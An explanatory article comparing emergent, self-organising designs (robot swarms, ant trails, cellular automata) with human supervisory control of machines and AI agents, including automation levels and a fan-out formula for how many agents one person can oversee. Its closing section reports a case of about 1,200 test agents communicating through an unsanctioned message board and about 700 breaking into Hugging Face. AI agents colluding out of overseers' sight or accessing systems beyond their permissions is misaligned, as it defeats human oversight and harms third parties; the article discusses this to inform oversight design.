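# Emergent complexity and designed supervisory control as architectures for advanced AI systems

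## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

Emergent complexity and designed supervisory control are two approaches to building AI systems from many parts. In an emergent design, the parts, which may be robots, programs or language models, act on what they can sense nearby, and the behaviour of the whole arises from their interactions with nobody directing it. In a supervised design, a person or a program has the standing power to approve, forbid, change or stop what the parts do. Engineers have used both for decades in robotics and industrial control. Anyone who puts several language models to work on one job now faces the same choice. The debate is no longer only about efficiency, because some advocates of emergence expect good decisions, as well as skills, to arise without a supervisor.

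### One warehouse run in two ways

Suppose a warehouse needs robots to carry goods from storage to a drop-off point, urgent goods first. Alboraei, Groves and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags*, built a small version with no central scheduler. Three robots and seven carriers (four-legged stands that hold the goods) share a square arena 3.75 metres across. A tag on each carrier broadcasts the urgency of its item over Bluetooth, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each robot wanders at random until it detects some available carriers, scores them, and goes to the highest:

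score = urgency × (α + proximity)

Proximity falls linearly from 9 for a carrier beside the robot to 0 for one 3.6 metres or more away. The designers set the constant α, and a larger α gives urgency more weight. With α at 0.7, a carrier of urgency 9 at 2.7 metres scores 26.55 and a carrier of urgency 3 at 0.9 metres scores 22.35, so the robot drives to the farther one.

The team compared this rule with robots that simply took the nearest carrier, running 15 to 17 trials per setting. The share of the most urgent carriers that were also among the earliest deliveries rose from 0.41 to 0.64, while throughput fell by about 1 per cent. Raising α to 3 or 9 helped less (0.52 and 0.54), probably because several robots then headed for the same urgent carriers and got in each other's way, although crowding is not part of any robot's rule.

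*From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) describes a working warehouse with the opposite arrangement, in which a central program plans paths for 100 robots, including forklifts. Every ten seconds, the program releases at most a few steps of each robot's path. A robot may begin a step only after all conflicting steps earlier in the order have finished. For example, a small shelf-carrying robot scheduled to cross after a forklift waits until the forklift has completely left the crossing. If the forklift is late, the program can let the smaller robot go first, provided neither has started to cross. Over three days, the fleet completed about 30,000 tasks. Cao also proves that, given a workable plan, robots that wait for their releases will neither collide nor deadlock, whereas the swarm trials include no comparable proof.

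The trade-off between the two designs is hard to measure, and these results don't rank them, since one comes from three robots in a laboratory and the other from a hundred in a real building. According to the review *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), robots that work out their own costs mostly reach solutions that are only locally best, because they lack data about distant robots. Alboraei and colleagues argue against a central scheduler because it needs more infrastructure and gives the warehouse a single point of failure.

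### Architecture, supervisor, self-organisation, emergence

An *architecture* is the arrangement of a system's parts, including what information each part has and which parts make decisions. In the swarm, each robot detects the tags within range and chooses its actions by a *local rule*, which uses only the robot's own state and what it can sense nearby. In Cao's warehouse, one program monitors the whole fleet and decides which units move.

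That program is a *supervisor*, a person or program with the standing power to approve, forbid, change or stop what other parts do. The supervisor is human in *Late Autumn* (2026), where AI agents rewrite a warehouse's planning code and a change reaches the physical robots only after an engineer understands and trusts it. An *agent* here is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reacting to the results, though robotics papers often call any robot an agent. Engineers call it *supervisory control* when a machine acts by itself while a supervisor sets its goals, watches and intervenes.

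*Self-organisation* is order, or a division of labour, that forms without an outside director. *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes it from emergence, though people often use the two words as synonyms. A self-organised system can have a leader. If a team elects its own leader, who then directs everyone from an explicit plan, the team has organised itself, but the result is not emergent because the leader holds the plan. A gas at rest has an emergent property without being self-organised, since its volume emerges from the attraction and repulsion of its particles but its order never increases.

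Their account also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because data may come in from outside but control instructions may not. The carrier tags are a borderline case, since an operator can influence the robots from outside by rewriting an item's urgency, but the robots still make the choices.

*Emergence* is behaviour of a system that arises from interactions between its parts and that nobody programmed into any of them. A clear example is the simulated warehouse in *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), where the robots have no map. Each robot broadcasts to its neighbours how recently it was in the delivery area, and a robot carrying a requested item moves towards the neighbour that was there most recently. Loaded robots therefore tend to reach the delivery area, although none of them stores its location.

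### Weak emergence is enough

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) presents a modest view of how much novelty emergence involves. In a system of small parts that change from one moment to the next according to a rule, a large-scale property is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from that rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, settles down after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, though nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for this pattern. It has been proved that no algorithm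 can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever stabilise, because one can build a universal computer inside the game. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds a second condition, that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning roughly that they have a description shorter than a full list of what every part is doing.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon *strongly emergent* when nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about its parts, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its philosophical defenders kept citing the same papers, most of them about twenty-five years old, as evidence that the concept was useful to science.

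The choice between emergent and supervised designs does not depend on who is right about that. A robot swarm or a team of language models runs software, so its behavior follows from its code, its inputs and any random draws. *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Kim, 2024) classes a trained neural network's predictive ability as weakly emergent because no single artificial neuron has it, yet the neurons' interactions fully determine it. Bedau's test is stricter, because it also requires that simulation be the only way to derive the result. Designers and supervisors cannot predict what a weakly emergent system will do by reading its rules, so they have to run it and observe. They may still be able to stop a system they cannot predict.

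### Where abilities come from, and who holds decisions

Arguments about emergence often confuse the question of where a system's abilities come from with the question of who has final control over its decisions. A trained neural network shows why the two need separate answers. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's errors shrink, and its abilities come from how those numbers work together, without anyone writing them in. If the network's output goes straight to a machine, the network controls the decision, but adding an engineer who can refuse the output gives that control to the engineer without changing any of the numbers inside the network.

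| | Engineers wrote the ability in | The ability emerged |
|---|---|---|
| **No supervisor holds the decisions** | A payroll program that runs unattended overnight | The robots without maps in *Swarm Performance Indicators*; a trained network whose output takes effect at once |
| **A supervisor holds the decisions** | The fleet in Cao's warehouse | The code-writing agents in *Late Autumn*; a trained network whose output a person must approve |

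The table is a simplification because decisions in a system occur at several levels, and different parties can make them. In *Late Autumn*, for example, the engineer approves a change to the planning code but does not approve each turn that a robot then makes.

Some designers aim for the lower-right cell. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) proposes a robot fleet whose coordination emerges from relations among the robots' control programs, with an added layer of human oversight.

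De Wolf and Holvoet might object that this cell should be empty, because they list decentralised control among the marks of emergence. They argue that central control of the whole is possible only if some central part has a representation of the global behaviour, such as a plan, and that the behaviour is then no longer new relative to the parts. That seems right about a director, who has to know what the whole should do, but a supervisor with a veto needs to know much less. The engineer can refuse a change without knowing how the agents came up with it, and De Wolf and Holvoet grant that the actions of the parts remain controllable.

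Although the questions are logically separate, a supervisor that delayed every step could prevent the interactions that produce the ability. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

The right-hand column of the table uses "emerged" broadly, and not everyone would apply the word to trained networks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of a language model emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Their definition drew on the physicist Philip Anderson's slogan "more is different", as *Emergence* (2025) recounts. Three-digit addition became a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1 per cent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

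Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think a jump in performance of this sort shows very little. Later work found that some of the jumps become smooth improvement under a more finely graded score. More fundamentally, they argue that surprise and suddenness have little to do with emergence as scientists use the word. For them, emergence requires at least a coarser description that leaves out the detail and still predicts what happens, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow without tracking molecules. Applying this test to a language model requires examining its internals. Their most suggestive example is a network trained only on legal moves in Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They are cautious even about this example, because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence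 that the network uses it to choose moves is weak.

They then distinguish *emergent capability* from *emergent intelligence*. A system has an emergent capability when it performs a task by means of such new internal structure. It has emergent intelligence when it uses compact internal concepts to solve a broad range of problems, adapting ideas from one field to another with little effort. A calculator is very capable because of the functions engineers built into it, but it is not intelligent in this sense because it cannot draw an analogy between two of those functions or modify one to make a third. On this view, people do "more with less", while language models may be doing "more with more".

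In September 2025 they judged that language models showed at most emergent capability, and that emergent intelligence in them was unproven. A list of hard problems solved since then would not by itself refute them, because they judge intelligence by how economically a system solves problems, not by whether it solves them. A system could therefore fail their test while outperforming every human at running a warehouse, and someone deciding whether to give it that job mostly cares whether it succeeds.

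### Three senses of sound judgement

A system needs *sound judgement* if nobody is going to check its decisions. Neither capability nor intelligence, as defined here, amounts to sound judgement, which covers three separable things.

*Accuracy* is getting the facts right, such as which aisle the pallet is in or how long the detour takes. One can usually score it against a record. *Moral acceptability* concerns what the system does with the facts. A planner may correctly calculate that the quickest route passes close behind a person loading a shelf, and still send a forklift down it. More accuracy would not help, because somebody has to supply a standard for what is acceptable, and stock records don't contain one. *Restraint* is stopping or asking when the situation calls for it. If the label on a drum is unreadable, a system with restraint leaves the drum where it is and calls someone, even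 if its best guess about the contents is probably correct. Too much restraint is also a failure, since a robot that stops for every smudged label is no use.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If a team of agents answers more quiz questions correctly than a single agent, that is evidence about its accuracy, but not about whether it would have stopped at the drum.

### How the two designs developed

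From the 1950s to the 1970s, most AI researchers tried to create intelligence with programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. A typical robot of that school built a model of the room and computed a plan before moving. The rival, bottom-up idea is older than the field of AI. De Wolf and Holvoet trace "self-organisation" to a 1947 paper by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who applied it to systems that change their own organisation. The bottom-up view became prominent again in the 1980s. Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings without a central plan, connectionists trained networks of simple units, and researchers in artificial life studied how lifelike patterns arise from simple rules. In a separate line of research on supervision during the same years, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described how people oversee machines that mostly run themselves.

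Learned networks settled the question of where abilities come from. Language models acquire most of their abilities in training, and the method has also reached warehouse robotics. Amazon had deployed hundreds of thousands of robots by 2025, and *DeepFleet* (2025) describes a set of models the company developed that learn how whole fleets move. The question of who makes the decisions remained open, and it became more pressing in 2025 and 2026 as developers combined language models into teams. In some teams, an agent called an *orchestrator* assigns work to the other agents and may check their output. In others, the agents read one another's messages and decide among themselves who does what.

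## How local rules produce global behaviour

A robot from the 1980s, a colony of ants and a ring of cells holding ones and zeros show clearly how order can form without a director, because their rules are short enough to follow by hand. Teams of language models that divide up work among themselves are too complicated to show this clearly.

### A robot controlled in layers

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the dominant design in the mid-1980s still had a robot model the room and plan before moving. Such a robot could do nothing until its sensing, planning and execution systems all existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work by behaviour instead. He built a complete robot that could only avoid things, debugged it, and then added layers without altering the existing ones. He called this the *subsumption architecture*.

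Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires. The modules share no memory and don't acknowledge messages, which often get lost. A module can *inhibit* another's output, blocking messages on that line for a set time, or *suppress* another's input, replacing the usual messages with its own.

The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things. It uses a ring of twelve sonar sensors to measure the distance and direction of nearby objects. If something is dead ahead, one module sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward. Another module treats each detected object as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds the forces up. When the total is large enough, the robot turns and moves away. With only this layer running, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until somebody came near. Two people could herd it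 through a doorway.

The next layer makes the robot wander. It has no sensors of its own. About every ten seconds it picks a new heading and combines it with the total force from the layer below to set a course that bends around obstacles. The resulting command suppresses the lower layer's command to turn and flee.

The third layer makes the robot explore. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer inhibits the wandering and looks for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but that module wasn't ready, so he used a sonar routine instead. The layer then sends headings towards the far end of the corridor and tracks progress from the wheels' rotation. These headings replace the random ones but still pass through the wandering layer's avoidance module, so the robot steers around people who walk in front of it and carries on.

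No module holds a model of the whole room or chooses among all the robot's goals. Brooks later argued against central models in general. The exploring layer does contain a path-planning module, but it plans one trip at a time and sends its headings as ordinary messages on a wire. The higher layers have only partial control over the lowest and simplest layer. They can replace its steering commands, but no wire that Brooks describes blocks its halt signal, so it can apparently still stop the robot from moving forward.

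Some of the robot's useful behaviour, such as abandoning unreachable goals, was not written into any module. When the sonar readings were wrong, the exploring layer sometimes chose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot drove up to the wall and stopped when the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled. After a few seconds, the module that checked for idleness started a new search, and the robot drove elsewhere.

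Brooks's evidence for robustness is weak by present standards. The robot spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, and he remarks that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". He reports no comparison with another robot in the same conditions. The structural argument is stronger, because the lower layers still produce sensible behaviour if a higher layer fails to issue a command in time.

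### How ants find a short path

Brooks specified by hand which modules could override others. An ant colony has no such preset hierarchy, and its members influence each other mostly through what they leave on the ground. Many species deposit a chemical called *pheromone* as they walk, and other ants tend to go where there is more of it.

*Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes a famous experiment in which Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by two bridges of equal length. At first the ants chose at random. By chance, one bridge soon had slightly more pheromone, which attracted more ants, which laid more pheromone, until the whole colony was using it. This is *positive feedback*, in which a small lead increases the rate at which the lead grows. Over repeated trials, the colony settled on each bridge about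 half the time.

With bridges of unequal length the same process does something useful. Ants that happen to take the short bridge get back sooner, so the short bridge receives its pheromone earlier and gains the first lead. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, studied this case, and the resulting model gives the probability that the next ant takes bridge 1:

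p₁ = (m₁ + k)ʰ / [(m₁ + k)ʰ + (m₂ + k)ʰ]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of ants that have already used each bridge. The constant k keeps the choice close to random while few ants have passed, and h sets how sharply ants favour the busier bridge. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for h fit the experiments well. Suppose 60 ants have taken bridge 1 and 40 have taken bridge 2. The next ant takes bridge 1 with probability 80² / (80² + 60²), which is 0.64. That is more than the bridge's 60 per cent share so far, so its share tends to grow. If h were 1, the probability would be 80/140, or 0.57, and the share would tend to shrink.

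In this formula every past crossing counts for ever. The second formula, from a computer algorithm called Ant System, adds forgetting. Dorigo and others developed it in the early 1990s for problems such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Simulated ants each build a tour, preferring links between cities that carry more pheromone and links that are short. After each round the program updates the pheromone τ on every link:

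τ ← (1 − ρ) × τ + the sum of Q/L over all ants that used the link

The evaporation rate ρ is the fraction of pheromone that disappears each round, L is the length of an ant's tour, and Q is a constant. Suppose two links both start with a pheromone level of 10, with ρ at 0.5 and Q at 100. If one ant uses the first link in a tour of length 10, that link's level becomes 5 + 100/10 = 15. If another ant uses the second link in a tour of length 20, its level becomes 5 + 100/20 = 10. Links in shorter tours gain pheromone relative to the rest, and a link that no ant uses loses half its pheromone every round.

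The algorithm is less local than the behaviour of real ants. After all the simulated ants have finished, the program computes the length L of each tour and sets the pheromone deposits accordingly, whereas no insect knows the length of its finished tour. One of the most successful later versions, MAX–MIN Ant System, lets only the ant with the best tour deposit pheromone, so some part of the program has to compare all the tours. It also keeps every pheromone value between a fixed minimum and maximum. Dorigo and colleagues describe another variant, Ant Colony System, in which each ant reduces the pheromone on links it has just used so that the ants behind it will try other links. The designers of these algorithms evidently did not expect positive feedback alone to settle on a good solution.

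### When the trail leads nowhere good

Goss and colleagues gave ants a long path first and opened a shorter one only after the trail had formed. In most trials, the majority stayed on the long path.

The choice formula predicts this. If 500 ants have used the long path and none the short one, the next ant takes the short one with probability 20² / (20² + 520²), or roughly one chance in 680. Because so few ants take the short path, it gets almost no pheromone. The long trail would evaporate if the ants stopped using it, but they renew it faster than it fades. Mathematical models predict that a colony can stay on an established trail for much longer than the pheromone lasts. Big-headed ants seem to reduce the problem by using two pheromones: a weak, lasting one that they lay while exploring and a strong, short-lived one that they lay while exploiting food.

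A colony that settles on the long path still gets food, but following a trail can also kill ants. In an *ant mill*, some army ants lose the main trail and begin to follow one another in a closed circle. Each lap adds to the trail that keeps them there, and they may continue until they die of exhaustion. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill about 370 metres around, which took each ant two and a half hours to complete. The classic study, *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944), compares the milling of army ants with that of schooling fish.

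Each ant in the mill is correctly applying the rule that ordinarily brings the column to food and home again, which is to follow the ant in front. But nothing an ant can sense distinguishes a circle of 370 metres from a straight road. More ants would make the problem worse by strengthening the trail. A person standing over the mill could see the problem and break the circle with a stick, without knowing how to run an ant colony.

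### A task with a right answer

Nobody gave the ants a goal, and "a short path" is an observer's description of what they do. In the *density classification task*, by contrast, researchers specify the result first and then look for a local rule that produces it.

The setting is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, a relative of the Game of Life. Cells sit in a ring, each holding a 1 or a 0. At every step all the cells update together by the same rule, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of a few cells on either side. The task is to make every cell end as a 1 if the ring starts with more ones than zeros, and as a 0 if it starts with more zeros. *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules* points out that this is trivial for a program that can count the whole ring. It is difficult here only because each cell's update uses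 so little of the ring.

The obvious rule is for each cell to copy the majority among itself and its two neighbours. Take the ring 1101100, which has four ones and three zeros and whose last cell is next to its first. After one step it becomes 1111100. It then stays at five ones and two zeros, even though every cell is following the rule, because each of the last two cells has a zero beside it and so the majority it copies is zero.

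A cleverer rule, by Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin, also takes a majority of three, but a cell holding 0 uses its own value and those of two cells to its left, while a cell holding 1 uses its own value and those of two cells to its right. This rule does much better but still gets about 30 per cent of starting rings wrong when ones and zeros are nearly balanced, according to Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (1997). Other researchers used genetic algorithms, which score many candidate rules on sample rings, keep the best and recombine them. By 1997, the evolved rules had matched but not beaten the hand-made one, typically classifying about 80 per cent of all possible starting rings correctly.

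*Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) gives a higher figure for the hand-made rule, 97 per cent of the *densities* on a ring of 149 cells. Counting by density presumably gives the easy, lopsided rings as much weight as the balanced ones, though most possible rings are close to balanced. By 2015 the best single rules known had come from evolutionary search.

In 1995 Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no single two-state cellular automaton rule on a ring can always classify density correctly, meaning identify which state most cells start in. *Deterministic Computing Mechanism for Perfect Density Classification* (2016) describes this proof and the results that followed it. The same limit holds for cells with more than two states and for two-dimensional grids.

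No rule can classify rings of every length correctly. To turn a mixed ring into all ones, a rule must at some step increase the number of ones. We can join many copies of a ring on which it does so into a larger ring, then add a solid block of zeros or ones so that the ones fall just short of half. The rule must leave this block unchanged, except near its edges, because all zeros and all ones are its two final states. After one step, every copy has gained ones, and ones are now in the majority. The larger ring should end as all zeros because it began with more zeros, but its new state should end as all ones. Since the first state leads to the second, both end the same way, and the rule must get one of them wrong.

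### Two rules and a clock

Fukś got around the proof by using two rules, one after the other. The first is the *traffic rule*, number 184 in the standard list. If each 1 is a car and each 0 is an empty space, a car moves one cell to the right when that cell is empty and otherwise waits. The second is number 232, the majority-of-three rule that got stuck above. On a ring of L cells, the traffic rule runs for (L − 2)/2 steps and then the majority rule runs for (L − 1)/2, both rounded down. With seven cells, the traffic rule runs for two steps and the majority rule for three.

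| Step | Rule applied | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 1101100 |
| 1 | Traffic (184) | 1011010 |
| 2 | Traffic (184) | 0110101 |
| 3 | Majority (232) | 1111010 |
| 4 | Majority (232) | 1111101 |
| 5 | Majority (232) | 1111111 |

In the first step, the cars in cells 2 and 5 have space ahead and move, while those in cells 1 and 4 are blocked. In the second step, every car moves except the one in cell 3. The number of cars never changes, so the traffic rule can't accidentally change whether ones or zeros are in the majority, as a rule used alone must. It only spreads the cars out. Fukś tracks the places where the alternating pattern 1010 breaks down. Surplus zeros drift right, surplus ones drift left, and they cancel where they meet. If ones are in the majority, only surplus ones remain, and no two zeros are left side by side.

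This removes the pair of zeros that made the majority rule fail by keeping each other in place. The remaining pair of adjacent ones grows by one cell at each end per step, from two cells to four to six, and then fills the ring. Fukś proves that the procedure works for every ring, and that an exactly even split ends in an alternating pattern.

The cells follow local rules throughout, but local information does not determine when they should change from one rule to the other. That depends on the length of the ring, which is not available to any cell, and all the cells must switch at once. Switching too early can give the wrong result. The ring 1111000, which also has four ones, becomes 1110100 after one traffic step, still with two zeros together. Switching then sends it back to 1111000, where it freezes. With both traffic steps, it correctly ends in all ones.

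Somebody who knows the size of the ring, or at least an upper limit on it, therefore has to set the clock. Even if each cell carried its own counter, the number to count to would still come from outside. This is a small amount of imposed design, much less than a supervisor, because the clock doesn't monitor the cells and would switch at the same step whatever they were doing. Fukś compares the arrangement to an assembly line, or to the division of labour between organs in a body. He adds that the existence of a perfect pair of rules doesn't show whether evolution could find one.

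*Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* describes a version that needs no clock, in which each cell applies one of the two rules at random at each step. The more often cells apply the traffic rule, the more accurate the ring becomes, up to any level short of perfection, but the longer it takes. The two-rule method does not extend easily to two-dimensional grids. When Fukś attempted this in *Solving two-dimensional density classification problem with two probabilistic cellular automata* (2015), the direct version of his solution failed, and he had to add random choices to both rules.

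### From the rule to the result, and back

Local rules can give robust behaviour, but that behaviour is hard to predict from the rules, so people usually run the system to see it. Brooks tested his control layers in a simulator that deliberately added noise to the sonars and wheels, because he thought anything less realistic led to wrong control programs. Some of the best ant algorithms have been proved to find an optimal solution eventually, but Dorigo and colleagues point out that the proofs don't indicate how long this will take.

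Fukś's rings are an exception under Bedau's definition of weak emergence. Before 1997, one had to run such a ring to learn how it would end, but now one can predict the result by counting the ones. By Bedau's strict test, the outcome is therefore no longer weakly emergent, even though each cell still responds only to nearby cells. So "hard to derive" often describes the state of our mathematics as much as the system. A designer may be lucky enough to find a shortcut, though this one required a special pair of rules.

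Finding a rule that produces a desired result is harder still. The density task can be stated in one sentence, but a rule that covers three cells on each side has 128 entries in its table, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. Researchers had to search among them by scoring samples. Finding a rule is hard partly because a local rule can only use local information. An ant's rule includes pheromone but not distance, and a cell's rule includes its neighbours' states but not the overall majority. The designer has to choose a local quantity that usually correlates with the aim, but in the long trail, the mill and the frozen ring, following that quantity did not achieve the aim.

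Observing global behaviour isn't enough to determine the local rules either. For two decades the double-bridge results seemed to show that each ant reacts disproportionately to pheromone, because in the choice formula one bridge wins only if h is greater than 1. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone around each one from how many ants had passed. Across about 600,000 tracked movements, an ant's average turn was proportional to the difference between the pheromone on its left and right, divided by their sum. That corresponds to an h of 1, which should prevent the colony from choosing a bridge.

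But when Perna and colleagues gave this rule to simulated ants on a double bridge, about 70 per cent of them still ended up on one branch. The ants' unsteady walking made their choice sharper than the rule alone would. An ant that aims a little to the right and wobbles only slightly will nearly always arrive on the right, so a mild preference at each step becomes a strong one by the time it reaches the fork. The earlier researchers had fitted their formula to the colony's overall behaviour but interpreted it as the rule each ant follows.

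## How people supervise machines, and how many they can supervise

A person who supervises robots or software agents usually has several to look after, can't see most of what they are doing, and has to step in before they cause damage. Breaking up an ant mill with a stick is easier, because there is only one mill, it moves slowly, and anyone who looks down can see what is wrong. Engineers and psychologists have studied how people supervise machines for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and robotics laboratories. Much of what they found applies to people who supervise AI agents.

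### Five functions and ten levels

Sheridan compared the supervisor of a machine to a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves the details to them and gets summaries back. He divided the supervisor's role into five functions, which *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* lists in the order they occur. The supervisor *plans* what the machine should do and *teaches* it by turning the plan into instructions. While the machine works, the supervisor *monitors* it and, if necessary, *intervenes*. Afterwards the supervisor *learns* from what happened and plans the next job differently.

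Suppose someone asks a coding agent to make a shop's website faster. Planning includes choosing which parts of the site the agent may change, and teaching includes writing the request and giving the agent access to a test server. The person monitors the agent by reading its progress messages, and intervenes after noticing that it has started rewriting the payment page. The person learns from this and mentions the payment page in the next instructions. Only monitoring must continue as long as the machine runs, and it causes most of the difficulties described below.

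In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also proposed a ten-level scale of automation, running from fully manual work to full automation (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, 2015). The wording has varied since then. This table paraphrases the version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
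|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
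| 10 | Decides everything and acts without involving the person |

One system can be at several levels at once. The same paper applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A coding agent might read files at level 10 and delete them at level 5.

### Approval before an action, and watching with a veto

When the supervisor does not respond, a machine at level 5 waits, while a machine at level 6 goes ahead. Requiring approval therefore prevents machines from acting while the supervisor is away, but it leaves them idle. It protects less well when the supervisor is present but bored, because the supervisor has to answer a request for every action, including the harmless ones, and people can approve repeated requests without reading them.

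A supervisor with a veto needs to respond only when something looks wrong, but the veto works only if they can notice the problem, understand it and react in time. If an agent can delete a database in two seconds and its supervisor needs twenty to read the command, the supervisor can't stop the deletion. From level 7 upwards, the machine acts before the person hears about it, so a stop button can prevent only later actions. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the first one.

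People who use coding agents tend to move from approving each action towards watching the agent work. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

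The two trends are consistent, since someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt. But we can't tell from the higher rate whether experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes, because they may be giving it harder work, on which it makes more mistakes.

### The fan-out formula

Suppose a machine can run for N minutes before it needs attention, and each check takes A minutes. The machine then occupies its supervisor for A minutes out of every N + A, a share of A / (N + A). The number of machines that fit into one person's time is 1 divided by that share:

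agents per person = (N + A) / A = N/A + 1

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots one person can supervise *fan-out*. They define the unattended time N as how long a robot can be neglected before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum.

If an agent can work unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of checking, it takes up 3 minutes in every 33, or one eleventh of the supervisor's time. One person can therefore supervise 11 such agents, but has no spare time and gets back to the first agent just as its 30 minutes run out.

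A group of 1,000 such agents needs 91 supervisors. One person would take 50 hours to check all 1,000 agents once. To keep up, that person would need either agents that can run unattended for almost 50 hours or checks that take less than two seconds each.

Doubling the unattended time or halving the checking time would raise the number of machines one person can supervise from 11 to 21. Olsen and Goodrich warn, however, that a longer unattended time can be worthless. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach an obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets no more done. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work independently for hours but still need more attention overall, because the instructions take so long to write. Writing a detailed specification for an AI agent can create the same problem.

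The "+ 1" in the formula applies only if a machine keeps working while the person attends to it. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* (2004) that this varies. A car moves while the driver steers, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. If the agents in the example pause during their checks, only ten of the eleven are working at any moment.

### What happened when people drove many robots

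Olsen and Wood tested the formula on people who guided simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. Some early participants took their payment without trying very hard, so the researchers turned the sessions into races with cash prizes.

People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a short way ahead. With the planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a less cluttered maze and fell to 4.0 when a smaller display forced people to scroll around the original maze. The number of robots a person can handle evidently depends on the machines, the task and the screen as well as on the person.

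These results support the formula only indirectly. Attention happens mostly in the user's head, so Olsen and Wood couldn't time it. Instead, they calculated it from the formula and checked whether it came out about the same for all three kinds of robot, which had identical controls. It did in two of the contests, but not in the one with scrolling.

A contest with robots of different speeds suggests why. As the average number of bouncing robots in motion rose from 1.6 to 4.4, the calculated effort per robot rose from about 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood had predicted a similar increase, because a person with more robots spends more time choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing. If A grows with the size of the group, the simple formula overestimates how many agents one person can supervise. In the earlier example, if each check took six seconds longer for each agent beyond the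 first, the supervisor could manage 8 agents instead of 11.

People can supervise even fewer robots when they don't trust them. The researchers first estimated how long robots could be left unattended by letting them run until they got stuck, but these estimates were much too high. People redirected the robots early when they saw trouble coming, or gave them only short tasks because they did not trust them to sort out small problems.

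### Fewer than ten?

The management writer Tom Davenport thinks people have already lost track of AI agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that a human can stay in the loop only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms.

He gives no measurement to support the number. It agrees quite well with the mazes, and with the worked example once the checks get longer. But no single number can be right for all agents, because N and A differ between jobs. An agent that sorts holiday photographs could probably run for a day without harm, but few people would give an agent unsupervised access to their bank account for half an hour.

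Davenport goes further and says that no group of people could keep track of a larger number either. The formula implies otherwise, since 91 people could share the 1,000 agents, but it assumes that each agent is a separate job. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues likewise predict a team's performance only "under certain independence assumptions" in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*.

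In Davenport's best example, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently. Instead, they found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A supervisor who watched eleven of those agents closely would have seen only a small fraction of the traffic. The problem lay in the interactions between agents, as it does in an ant mill, so adding supervisors who each watched a few agents would not have revealed it.

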